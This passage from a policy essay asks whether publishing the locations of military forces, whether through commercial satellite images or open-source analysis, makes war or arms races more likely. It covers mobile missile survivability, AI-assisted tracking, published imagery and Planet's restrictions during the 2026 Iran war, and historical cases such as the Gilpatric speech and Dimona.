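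These three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off caused only part of that spending, and the size of that part is unknown. Vaynman has since given more weight to domestic politics, arguing in a 2026 book that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

Better technology may not remove the trade-off either, because information used to monitor an agreement can also reveal targets. Vaynman's seminar at Harvard's Belfer Center, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, started from this problem. Coe and Vaynman suggest that satellites help explain why most arms control agreements date from the later twentieth century, but a satellite that can confirm a rival has only 100 launchers can probably also locate them. An article in War on the Rocks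 applies the same reasoning to monitoring agreements on AI.

### Silos and trucks

How much a published location helps an attacker depends heavily on whether the target can move. A missile silo can't move, and a rival with good satellites will usually know its coordinates well before anyone publishes them, so the owner relies on concrete and steel rather than secrecy to protect the missile.

That protection has become weaker for reasons that have little to do with exposure. Press's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* draws on his earlier work with Keir Lieber on counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's weapons. In 1985, two warheads from American Minuteman III missiles had roughly a 79 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo. Today two would have about a 96 percent chance, so an attack on 100 silos would leave about 4 intact instead of about 21. The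 improvement came from reducing the median miss distance from 183 metres to about 120, which required no new information about where the silos were.

Russia and China both have mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry missiles. These launchers survive mainly because an enemy doesn't know where they are. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where the attacker last saw it, a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. If the attacker's picture was already six hours old when the missile was launched, the radius would be 260 kilometres and the circle slightly larger than Belarus. Roads would confine the launcher to part of that area, but the attacker would still have a lot of ground to search.

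Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that destroying a mobile launcher confined to a single road would take at least several nuclear warheads and perhaps a dozen. If the launcher could use several roads or drive off-road, the attacker would need at least several dozen. Sending updated coordinates to a missile in flight would reduce the number, but the United States has avoided this for its nuclear missiles because an enemy might interfere with the signal.

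A published photograph showing a launcher on a road yesterday is nearly useless for targeting. A photograph of its base is more valuable, because launchers are easiest to destroy before they leave. Fetter and Sankaran worry that an attacker who could see launchers preparing to move might strike before they dispersed. The site near Krichev is a launcher base.

Published work could also help an attacker learn a force's habits. During the Cold War, the United States studied the patrol areas, routes and communications of Soviet submarines in peacetime so that it could find them in a war. Press thinks hunting mobile missiles works the same way. Years of published reports on garrisons, exercises and road improvements could add to what an attacker knows about a missile force, even if no single report revealed much.

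The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything, since a few surviving nuclear weapons could destroy several cities. If it has a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, and these chances are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is 77 percent against 5 launchers, 36 percent against 20 and less than 1 percent against 100. Exposing one base is therefore more dangerous to a state with a small force. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger expects monitoring to be harder to combine with security in South Asia and the Middle East because the forces there are relatively small. A first strike on the Soviet Union was thinkable in 1961 because the Soviets had only about 20 launch pads.

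### AI and the search for launchers

AI could find launchers faster, which would make old images less of an obstacle. The Japan Times (2018) carried a Reuters report that the United States was already funding secret programs to track mobile launchers with AI, in North Korea and elsewhere. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear deterrence, called finding launchers a natural task for pattern recognition. Winter-Levy thought AI might shrink the area an attacker had to search and bombard by orders of magnitude. He said developers could train such a system partly on public images, since China parades its launchers through Beijing. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, from June 2026, warns that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could help an attacker learn where launchers are.

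Others think weapons will remain easier to hide than to find. Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have only about 30 percent of the time over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather data for four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite could have photographed all four at once less than 1 percent of the time. Radar satellites work at night and through clouds, and some now cost less than $10 million each, but watching a large country continuously would take hundreds or thousands of them.

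The owner of the launchers can also respond cheaply, with netting over roads, decoys or faster trucks. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile designed to look like an ordinary lorry. In a 2023 Stanford FSI talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, Thomas MacDonald argued that scholars vastly underestimate how hard mobile missiles are to track because they assume the owners will operate them badly. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American radar system could follow China's launchers continuously, but thought the American arsenal was large enough that the launchers' survival still wasn't guaranteed.

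AI can also help states hide weapons programs. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, study secret bomb programs rather than missiles. They expect commercial demand to steadily improve the technologies that help a state build a bomb unnoticed, whereas detection has tended to improve in jumps after a crisis. They think detection is probably ahead today but are much less sure it will stay ahead in the coming years.

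An attacker would have trouble trusting even an AI system that worked well. The attacker could not rehearse a strike on every launcher, and the defender might save its best countermeasures for a real war. Lalwani asked whether a president would trust a system that was said to locate all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. She and Winter-Levy allow that a very fast takeoff in AI could change this. Short of that, AI seems more likely to make the owners of mobile missiles nervous than to make a disarming strike look safe. Press notes that even sceptics of AI tracking expect those owners to lose some confidence in their forces.

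### When the exposed state feels vulnerable

A loss of confidence can be dangerous even if nobody is planning an attack. In *Transparency and Strategic Stability*, Acton (2012) criticises advocates of disarmament for treating openness as always good. He writes that many of them avoid asking whether it could weaken deterrence, because they don't want to seem to endorse nuclear weapons. He argues that as long as these weapons exist, every state has an interest in avoiding transparency that sets off a build-up or makes nuclear use more likely.

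Publicly exposing a state's weapons can weaken crisis stability even if its rival learns nothing new, because the exposed state feels more vulnerable. Suppose analysts publicly identify the two garrisons where a state keeps its 12 mobile nuclear launchers. At the first sign of a crisis, the state has a good reason to scatter the launchers, whereas it might have waited if the garrisons had still seemed secret. Its rival then sees nuclear missiles leaving their bases and has to decide whether this is a precaution or preparation for an attack.

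But a state can also be vulnerable without realising it. According to Press, the United States was trailing every Soviet submarine during some periods of the Cold War, and the Soviet Union often didn't know how exposed its fleet was. The Soviets therefore had no reason to panic, but they also had less reason to build quieter submarines. Publishing this might have caused alarm at first and led to a safer Soviet fleet later. Whether that would have been stabilising overall probably depends on whether a crisis came before the new submarines were ready.

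### What major powers already have

Defenders of exposure can reply that the most capable attackers already have better pictures than the public, as shown by the photograph of an Iranian launch site that the American president released in 2019. The United States had apparently found the Krichev base too. If it tried to destroy Russian or Chinese launchers, it would surely rely on its own sensors rather than a report several weeks old.

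This reply is strong when the attacker is a major power and the target is large and fixed. But it also weakens the case that exposure calms rivals. If Washington learns nothing new from a picture about where to aim, it probably doesn't learn how much to fear either.

A government may also have images that it has not studied closely. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably has more data from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals than its analysts can analyze. An outsider who spends weeks comparing disused airfields might notice something that a government has photographed many times and overlooked. There is no good public evidence on how often this happens, because a government that learned of a target this way would have little reason to admit it.

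The reply is weakest for attackers without good satellites of their own, including smaller states and armed groups. They may gain the most from a published location, especially as accurate conventional weapons spread. Such an attacker might use a picture to hit a parked aircraft or a radar, though it could not use one to disarm Russia. This is why published images became controversial during the 2026 Iran war.

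## Published satellite images in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf states. In the days before the war, the Chinese company MizarVision posted labelled satellite pictures of American forces gathering in the region, including some at bases that Iran later hit. The war is therefore the most direct recent test of the argument that publishing locations helps an attacker.

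MizarVision uses AI to find and identify military equipment in satellite images. In late February it posted pictures of F-22 fighters at Ovda Air Base in Israel, and of tankers and E-3 radar planes at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*. A 26 February image of al-Udeid in Qatar showed one tanker, two transport planes and about seven attack helicopters. By 1 March the company had added images of bases in Jordan, Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, with aircraft types and air defences marked, according to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine*.

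News outlets soon published satellite images of damage at an American naval base in Bahrain and at Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait (The Spokesman-Review, *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*). In late March an Iranian strike destroyed an E-3 at Prince Sultan Air Base, where MizarVision had labelled E-3s a month earlier.

People who blame the satellite images usually claim that the images were public, that Iran used them, and that Iran could not have found the targets otherwise. The evidence for the first claim is solid, but the evidence for the second is thin. Most of the evidence on the third suggests that Iran could have found the targets without the images.

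### Where the pictures came from

MizarVision published the images, but it is less clear who took them because the company does not name its suppliers. Some of its pictures appear to come from Airbus and Vantor, a large American satellite company formerly called Maxar, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*. Vantor said it sells nothing to Chinese entities. Planet Labs, whose satellites photograph the Earth daily, said it had checked and that MizarVision's wartime images were not its own. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought MizarVision was buying many of its pictures from Jilin, a Chinese satellite fleet. If he is right, American restrictions could not have stopped MizarVision from getting those pictures.

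### Whether Iran used them

On 5 April, ABC News reported that some in the US Defense Intelligence Agency believed Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using MizarVision's material to plan missile and drone strikes. United24 Media, summarising that report, explains that the material was useful because it labelled and combined images, some of which were already on sale. That is plausible, since with labels a viewer doesn't have to work out which aircraft is a tanker and which is a transport plane. Anyone could find the pictures on social media, so someone in Tehran had probably looked at them.

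But the public evidence comes from anonymous sources and is contested. The Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by To Vima, could not determine whether or how Iran was using Chinese imagery. In a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, American officials and outside experts disagreed about whether such companies posed a real threat.

Iran struck bases that MizarVision had shown in satellite images, but this is weak evidence that it used the images for targeting. Iran damaged about 15 American sites, and MizarVision had published images of bases in at least seven countries in the region, so some bases would have been both shown and struck even if no Iranian officer had seen the company's posts. A strike on something that had just moved, and whose new position only MizarVision had shown, would be stronger evidence. Such evidence, if it exists, is probably classified.

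The US government imposed sanctions on three Chinese satellite firms on 8 May. According to the US State Department's *Fact Sheet*, MizarVision "published open-source images" of American military activity, and The Earth Eye "provided satellite imagery to Iran". The third firm, Chang Guang, had photographed American and allied military sites in support of Iranian requests, according to a Voice of America editorial. Washington treated publication as a form of help to Iran, and its stated reason for sanctioning MizarVision was the publication itself, not any use Iran had made of the images.

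There is even less evidence that Iran used images from American companies. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reported in May that there was none. Space specialists suggested to Reuters in March that Iran could have obtained such images through a third country, but nobody has shown publicly that it did.

### Whether Iran needed them

Iran seems to have had good satellite images of its own. In April the Financial Times reported, from leaked Iranian military documents, that the Revolutionary Guards had secretly acquired a Chinese satellite called TEE-01B in late 2024 and used it to guide strikes in March (Irish Times, *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases*, 2026). The satellite had photographed Prince Sultan Air Base, where Iran destroyed the E-3. Ifri (2026), a French research institute that cites the Financial Times, writes that Iran used the satellite to choose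 targets and assess the damage afterwards. Beijing dismissed the report as untrue (Prothom Alo, *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports*).

Beijing's denial matters less because Iran also published satellite images of its own strikes. Washington Post reporters laid more than a hundred of them over older Planet images and newer, blurrier ones from the European Copernicus satellites, and judged the Iranian images genuine. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told Columbia Journalism Review that the Iranians had "actually quite good targeting of their own". The Post had also reported that Russia was giving Iran targeting information.

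MizarVision's posts may still have been useful to Iran. A single satellite passes over a given base only at intervals, and an extra picture could show which aircraft had arrived since the last pass. But Chang Guang has more than 150 satellites, and Chinese state media say they can revisit a place up to 40 times a day. If Iran could ask Chang Guang for pictures, as Washington alleges, it would have had little need for MizarVision's posts. Iran in 2026 was not the kind of attacker that gains most from published locations.

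### Planet's restrictions

Planet nevertheless closed its archive in stages.

| Announced | Restriction | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 96-hour delay | Gulf states and nearby conflict zones, but not Iran |
| 9 March | 14-day delay | The same, plus all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Indefinite hold on images taken since 9 March | Iran and much of the Middle East |

Planet said the 96-hour delay was meant to keep "adversarial actors" from endangering allied personnel and civilians. It did not say whether the government had asked for it (Al-Monitor's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026)). When it extended the delay to 14 days, it told customers that it had consulted experts inside and outside government and had "genuine concerns of use of Planet data over Iran" (quoted in CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery*). In April Planet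 said that the US government had asked all satellite companies to withhold images voluntarily. It said it would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. The company had less to change because it had long refused to distribute images of American and allied bases. It also limited who could order new images or buy old ones of places where American and allied forces were operating.

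Governments had restricted wartime images before, usually without a formal order. In October 2001 the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in detail. The satellite company Planet had delayed its pictures of Gaza by 30 days. American law lets the government order companies to withhold images, a power known as shutter control that it has never formally used. Since 2020 the government has promised in its rules to limit any such order to the smallest area and shortest time necessary. That limit presumably doesn't apply when the government only asks a company to withhold images, and satellite companies have good reason to agree because the US government is their largest customer.

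Planet reopened much of its Middle East archive in early July, after nearly four months, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that Planet had restored only partial access by late November and that the restrictions also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon. The House Intelligence Committee has since asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate the industry. The European Union also confirmed limits on its own images, and an investigation found a 24-hour lag over Gaza and the West Bank (Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026)).

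Kevin O'Connell, who used to run the US Office of Space Commerce, doubts that the American restrictions worked. He said competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. If so, the restrictions mostly affected people who could not or would not buy from those competitors.

### What a delay protects

Delaying publication works when the target moves before the picture comes out. An aircraft carrier at 20 knots covers more than 3,500 kilometres in 96 hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar point when reporters asked about adversaries sharing intelligence with Iran, saying "ultimately we move things around."

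Suppose, as a rough model, that a parked aircraft stays in one spot for two days on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that it is still there after t days is then e^(−t/2).

| Age of the picture | Aircraft still in the same spot | Building still in the same spot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 88% | 100% |
| 96 hours | 14% | 100% |
| 14 days | 0.1% | 100% |

The two-day average is invented, but the contrast between aircraft and fixed targets would hold for any reasonable figure. Most of the protection for aircraft comes from the first few days of delay, and a two-week delay removes nearly all the remaining risk. Delay doesn't protect a hangar, fuel tank or fixed radar, because an attacker can aim at it using a picture from before the war.

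The table does not account for where aircraft usually park. If E-3s always use the same part of an airfield, an attacker that learns from another source that one has landed can use an old picture to decide where to aim. MizarVision's February image of Prince Sultan could have helped in this way. It could not have shown where the E-3 was parked on the day of the strike, but in March the company also posted maps that it said showed the locations of American aircraft in Saudi Arabia. By then Planet was already withholding its own new pictures of the area.

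Delaying images of buildings does have one use, which is to keep an attacker from seeing whether its missiles hit and whether it needs to fire again. Jeffrey Lewis, one of the researchers who located the Krichev base, said that the usual delay of 24 or 48 hours was never designed for a war lasting weeks or months (Hvylya). When Iran was firing wave after wave, a two-day-old picture could still help it plan the next one. This is a good argument for a longer delay, though not obviously for an indefinite one. Sam Lair, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told Columbia Journalism Review that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem" and that he wasn't sure the indefinite hold did.

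### What journalists could no longer check

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied that the United States was responsible. Reporters used satellite images to show that precision weapons had hit both the school and a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval compound. They also used videos to identify the missile as probably an American Tomahawk. A US military investigation later concluded that the United States was probably responsible, according to news reports cited in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

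The strike came a week before Planet's first delay. If the April rules had been in force, the same work would have depended on Planet agreeing to release the pictures, or on another supplier. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, said that even a two-week delay makes it harder to establish facts while events are unfolding. Benjamin Strick, another investigator, thought the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike mattered most, because that is when governments are arguing over what happened.

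The restrictions also made it harder to count the damage to American bases. The New York Times found strikes at 14 sites, and CNN counted 16 damaged installations. The Post found 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than the government had acknowledged. A military spokesperson quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) disputed that the damage was extensive but would not give specifics. Better images could have settled much of this disagreement. The restrictions were meant to deny Iran information, but they left American reporters relying partly on images that Iran had chosen to release. The Post had to begin with those images, and it found ten damaged structures that were missing from them.

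Journalists bought substitute images from Airbus and from Asian and South American suppliers, and used free radar data to map damage through cloud. These substitutes were often less sharp or less frequent. The BBC and the intelligence company Janes could not study the damage at many Iranian sites in detail until Planet reopened its archive. The damage included wrecked aircraft, sunken ships and cratered runways around Bushehr (InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026)).

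Some analysts suspect the government wanted to avoid embarrassment. Lair guessed that the indefinite hold was "probably driven by embarrassing things" that open-source work had revealed. For example, before the Pentagon gave details, CNN had published an image of the operations center in Kuwait where an Iranian drone killed six American service members. Bill Greer, a co-founder of the nonprofit satellite group Common Space, also doubted that protecting troops was the only reason for the hold.

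The timing and coverage of the restrictions give the suspicion some support. The April hold included pictures that were almost four weeks old, which are of little use for attacking aircraft or ships. It also covered Iran, which hardly needs satellites to see its own bases, though it might use them to look for American forces operating nearby. But the first delay fits the security explanation well, since it was short, covered the Gulf bases under attack and excluded Iran. The agencies involved have not explained the request, so the motive remains a guess. Security may have motivated the early delays, and embarrassment some of the later restrictions.

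### From wartime to peacetime

Iran was already under attack when it fired at the bases, so a published picture could affect what it hit but would have little effect on whether it fought. Most of the dispute about exposure concerns an earlier stage, when a state is still deciding whether to arm or attack. Villanueva (2026), in *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence*, makes a similar legal distinction between a picture of a base published months before a conflict and one released while the base is under threat.

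That distinction works for aircraft and ships, but less well for hangars, data centers and other fixed sites, because peacetime pictures of them are still accurate when war starts. To keep these pictures from an attacker, a government would have to suppress them permanently, even in peacetime, and persuade every other country's satellite companies to do the same.

The weeks before the war are more relevant to peacetime rivalry. MizarVision was publicly showing American aircraft as they massed within Iran's reach. Iran did not attack them first, as it might have if visible targets strongly tempted a nervous state to do so. But it had other reasons for restraint, above all the strength of the forces it would have provoked. The United States and Israel attacked despite the exposure, although Early and Gartzke's theory suggests that losing surprise should make an attacker more cautious. They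 were the stronger side, as Russia was in 2022 when it attacked after a publicly visible buildup.

The war is also a poor guide to nuclear targeting. Iran could do serious harm by destroying only a few aircraft and radars, but a strike meant to disarm a nuclear rival has to destroy nearly all of its nuclear weapons. Satellite images that were good enough for Iran's purposes would fall far short of what such a strike requires.

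## The case that exposure provokes build-ups

Once the public learns of a rival's program, a government that had decided to tolerate it may face domestic pressure to respond. The exposed state, which could have dropped the program quietly, must now abandon or continue it in public. Bargaining also gets harder, since leaders can make concessions more easily in private.

Domestic pressure can change what a government does without changing what it believes. In the earlier example of the security dilemma, state A held back as long as it put the chance of B arming below one third. Suppose A puts the chance at one in four. Restraint is worth 3 to A and arming 2.75, so A holds back. Now suppose that analysts publish pictures of B's factories, and A's leaders would lose public standing worth 2 if they held back while B armed. The value of restraint falls to 2.5, which is less than the value of arming,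 so A arms even though it still puts the chance of B arming at one in four.

### Satellite images and public opinion

The domestic argument depends on people paying attention to satellite pictures. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021), in *Private Eyes in the Sky*, tested this with survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers. They found that commercial satellite images can shift public opinion, making a government's message more effective when the images support it and less effective when they contradict it.

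So public pressure can go either way. If a president says a rival has disarmed and pictures show new missiles, the public may want a tougher policy. But the public may become less willing to pay for weapons if pictures of an empty field show that a president exaggerated a threat.

Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos give an example of the first kind. After meeting Kim Jong-un in 2018, President Trump declared that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat. Within months, news outlets carried commercial images of thirteen hidden North Korean missile bases. After a second summit collapsed in February 2019, analysts published pictures of North Korea rebuilding a missile site that it had partly dismantled. Trump eventually acknowledged that the arsenal had grown. But he met Kim again that June, so the embarrassment did not force him to abandon diplomacy. A president may be able to ignore such pictures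 even if they change the answers people give in a survey experiment.

Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* suggests that leaders worry that exposing a rival's weapons will create pressure for a more confrontational policy. It suggests that Washington probably knew about China's new silos before outside analysts found them in 2021, and may have kept quiet partly to avoid that pressure, though Washington may also have been protecting its sources.

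### Backing down or doubling down

Exposure can also lead a state to expand the activity it was hiding. *Doubling Down* (Jacob Otto and William Spaniel, 2021) models a state that secretly does something objectionable and an opponent that finds out. In the model, if the opponent exposes the activity, a state that cares little about it stops to save face, but a state that cares a great deal does more of it because it no longer has to keep the activity small to hide it.

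Suppose, with invented numbers, that the opponent loses 4 if the program stays secret, 10 if the state openly builds a larger one, and nothing if the state abandons it. Let q be the chance that the state persists after exposure. The opponent loses 10q on average by exposing the program and 4 by keeping quiet, so it should expose the program only if q is below 0.4. If it is sure that the state will persist, it does better to keep quiet, and the two rivals end up keeping the same secret. Otto and Spaniel call this a form of collusion.

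An unsure opponent will sometimes regret exposing the program. At q = 0.3, exposure is the better choice, with an expected loss of 3 instead of 4. But three times in ten the opponent will face the larger program, which it could have avoided by staying silent.

Otto and Spaniel also find that states may use secret action less often as it becomes more powerful. In the example, if the secret program did 7 units of harm to the opponent instead of 4, the opponent would expose it whenever q was below 0.7. States that would back down if caught would then have less reason to start. This finding favours exposure, since the threat of it can deter states from starting secret programs.

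The model assumes an opponent that suffers if it guesses wrong. An open-source analyst who finds a missile plant usually doesn't, and may not know how determined the plant's owner is. A government that would rather keep the secret can't stop the analyst from publishing it.

### Keeping quiet to protect a rule

Third countries can react as well. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson (2018) use the ban on new nuclear arsenals to study when publicizing a violation weakens an international rule. They describe two ways this can happen. A neighbour that learns of a secret bomb program may want its own bomb for protection. Countries that face no direct threat may conclude that cheating is common and that nobody will think much worse of them for doing it.

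Their model has an enforcer, a state A that may break the rule, and a state B that might then break it too. The enforcer sees what A does, but B doesn't. The enforcer wants as many states as possible to comply, and loses a little if it hides a violation. Suppose each complying state is worth 10 to the enforcer and hiding a violation subtracts 1. If A is already cheating, the enforcer's payoffs are as follows.

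| | Enforcer publicizes | Enforcer hides |
|---|---|---|
| A would stop if exposed | 20 | 9 |
| A would continue and B would not follow | 10 | 9 |
| A would continue and B would follow | 0 | 9 |

The enforcer gains by hiding the violation only when it can't make A stop and B would react by breaking the rule too. In this example, hiding lowers the enforcer's payoff by only 1, from 10 to 9, so even a small risk that B would follow is enough to justify it. If the enforcer puts that risk at r, publicity is worth 10(1 − r), which is less than 9 once r passes one in ten. If the penalty for hiding were 4, the risk would have to pass four in ten. The penalty is presumably larger when commercial satellites are likely to reveal the secret anyway, because the enforcer risks looking like an accomplice when it comes out.

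Carnegie and Carson then used declassified American documents to study thirteen secret nuclear programs that were active after the late 1960s. They recorded whether American officials expected pressure to stop each program and whether they expected other countries to react. The United States shared or leaked what it knew in eight cases and hid it in the other five (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990). In those five, officials thought they could not stop the program and feared that other countries would follow.

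South Korea was one of the eight. In 1975 American officials concluded that it was seeking a nuclear bomb, and feared the effect on North Korea and Japan. But South Korea depended on American loans, military aid and protection, so the officials expected it to give in. They consulted nuclear suppliers and leaked the story to newspapers to avoid criticising an ally openly. In January 1976 South Korea suspended talks on buying a reprocessing plant, which could have produced plutonium, and that December it suspended the whole weapons program. The threats to loans and military aid probably influenced South Korea more than the press coverage did.

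Brazil reacted differently when American officials publicized its nuclear program. The officials didn't expect Brazil to stop, and they went public because they thought only Argentina might react. The pressure angered both countries so much that they began to cooperate on nuclear technology, and neither built a bomb. This is evidence against the view that exposure usually provokes a race, though the two governments were already talking and neither expected the other to attack.

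Carnegie and Carson's study is good evidence that American officials feared the effects of publicity and acted on that fear. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because it mostly measures what they expected. Officials also thought North Korea could be made to comply, but it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Carnegie and Carson point out that Iraq and India were not American allies, so a wish to protect friends probably doesn't explain why the United States hid those countries' programs.

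Carnegie and Carson also see a long-term drawback to secrecy. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A has a secret program. If the enforcer finds every program and always publicizes what it finds, B can infer from its silence that there is no program. If the enforcer hides half of what it finds, B can only lower its estimate to 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 11 percent. A nervous B might arm against a program that doesn't exist. Carnegie and Carson suggest that a monitor with less freedom to choose what it reveals, such as an international organisation, could reduce this problem. Open-source analysts might do so too, at least for programs that are visible in satellite images.

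### Secrets that rivals keep for each other

Governments at war have also hidden what their enemies were doing. In *Secret Wars*, Austin Carson argues that states intervene secretly in foreign wars, and conceal each other's interventions, to keep those wars limited (discussed in E-International Relations' *Austin Carson*, 2019). In Korea in the early 1950s, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. Washington knew but kept quiet because an angry public might have demanded a wider war. Moscow also kept the secret, and the two governments needed no written agreement to do so.

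Carson uses the term "backstage" for the space where rivals can test each other and signal what they want without rousing their publics. Good Authority argues that commercial satellites have shrunk this space. If a rival moves missiles as a private warning, newspapers may now report it, and the other side then has to be seen to respond.

But a leaked secret can keep some of its value, because the state can still refuse to admit it. *Denying the Obvious* compares public reactions to attacks that a foreign state denies and attacks that it carries out openly. Denials had a significant calming effect, although an earlier study by Pischedda and Cheon had found none. If the effect holds more widely, a picture published by a private analyst may be less provocative than an official accusation or an admission, because the exposed state can dismiss the picture and the rival's government can say it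 is still checking.

### The Gilpatric speech

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense, told business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union. Only a month earlier, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles. The US government was now publicly accusing Nikita Khrushchev of weakness after he had spent years boasting about his missiles.

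Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long excerpts from Gilpatric's speech. He listed 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. He said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could do at least as much damage as the Soviets could by striking first. He contrasted Soviet "bluster" with the "hard facts of United States nuclear superiority". The excerpts give no figure for Soviet missiles, but a listener could infer that there were few.

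Gilpatric's speech was deliberate policy. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), he recalled that Kennedy had read it in advance and that Kennedy's national security adviser had written parts of it. It was meant to warn Moscow over West Berlin, which Khrushchev wanted Western troops to leave, and to persuade NATO allies to strengthen their conventional forces. Gilpatric travelled to Europe straight afterwards and found talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier. In another interview, held by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, he added that after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April 1961, the administration wanted to show Khrushchev that it did not feel weak.

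Some of what happened around Gilpatric's speech would have happened without it. Khrushchev dropped his deadline for settling Berlin on 17 October, four days before the speech. The Soviet Union exploded the largest nuclear bomb in history on 30 October, but Khrushchev had announced that test before the speech. Kennedy had sped up the building of missiles and missile submarines earlier in the year, and Gilpatric boasted of this build-up in his speech.

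The more serious charge is that the speech helped bring about the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev could claim near-equality as long as nobody could disprove it. Once the Americans had disproved it, he needed missiles that could reach the United States. He had few that could do so from Soviet territory, but plenty of shorter-range missiles that could do so from Cuba. Placing them there, as the Soviets planned in 1962, would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet missiles able to hit the American mainland.

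Historians disagree about Khrushchev's motives. He wrote in his memoirs that he wanted to protect Cuba from another invasion and to even up the balance of power. Notes from the Soviet leadership's meeting on 21 May 1962 list the missile plan under assistance to Cuba. Zelikow (2018), in *‘Documentary Evidence’ and Llewellyn Thompson’s Berlin/Cuba Assessment of Soviet Motives*, thinks that Berlin was the main reason. The missiles were due to be ready in November 1962, the same month in which Khrushchev had told Western governments he would settle Berlin. No document shows him connecting the two plans, but the Soviet leaders reviewed both at a single meeting on 1 July, and Zelikow finds it hard to believe that they saw no link. Other historians, such as Don Munton and David Welch, find the Berlin explanation the least plausible.

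Zelikow's account is more useful for judging the effects of publicity. The United States could defend West Berlin only by threatening nuclear war, and the threat was believable only if the Americans seemed to think they would come out ahead. In Zelikow's view, Khrushchev found this confidence arrogant and wanted to frighten the Americans out of it. On 12 May 1962, he spent hours with Kennedy's press secretary and was furious about an article by the journalist Stewart Alsop, whom the administration had used to publicize American superiority and its readiness to escalate over Berlin. Khrushchev said the idea of sending missiles to Cuba came to him the following week. That September he told a visiting American official that it had been a long time since the United States could "spank us like a little boy".

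The timing suggests that public boasting contributed to Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba, but it fits the Alsop article better than Gilpatric's speech, which came seven months before he had the idea. Both were also threats as well as disclosures, whereas an outside analyst could have published a count of Soviet launchers without threatening to use nuclear weapons over Berlin.

Khrushchev also had reasons to act that didn't depend on publicity. He knew that he had few long-range missiles and that the United States had missiles in Turkey and Italy, and he apparently already wanted many more of his own. The speech probably did little to make him want them, but it may have made him more willing to take a dangerous shortcut, because he could no longer bluff while he waited for them.

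### Dimona

In December 1960, American and British newspapers reported that Israel was secretly building a nuclear reactor with French help near Dimona, in the Negev desert. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament on 21 December that the reactor was for peaceful purposes. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, publicly warned of a future Israeli arsenal and said Egypt would attack if it became certain that Israel was making a bomb.

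Egypt did not attack in 1961, and it never built a bomb. In 1968 it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars all but five countries from having nuclear weapons. Critics of exposure would predict Nasser's threat but not his restraint. Ben-Gurion's denial probably helped, since it let Nasser say that the danger was not yet proven. Egypt also had little prospect of making a bomb quickly, whatever its public wanted.

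After the exposure, Israel admitted that it was building a reactor, denied that it was for weapons, and finished it. The exposure gave Washington a reason to ask for access, and American scientists first visited in May 1961. They found no evidence of weapons work, so the visits reassured people without slowing the program much. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a bomb.

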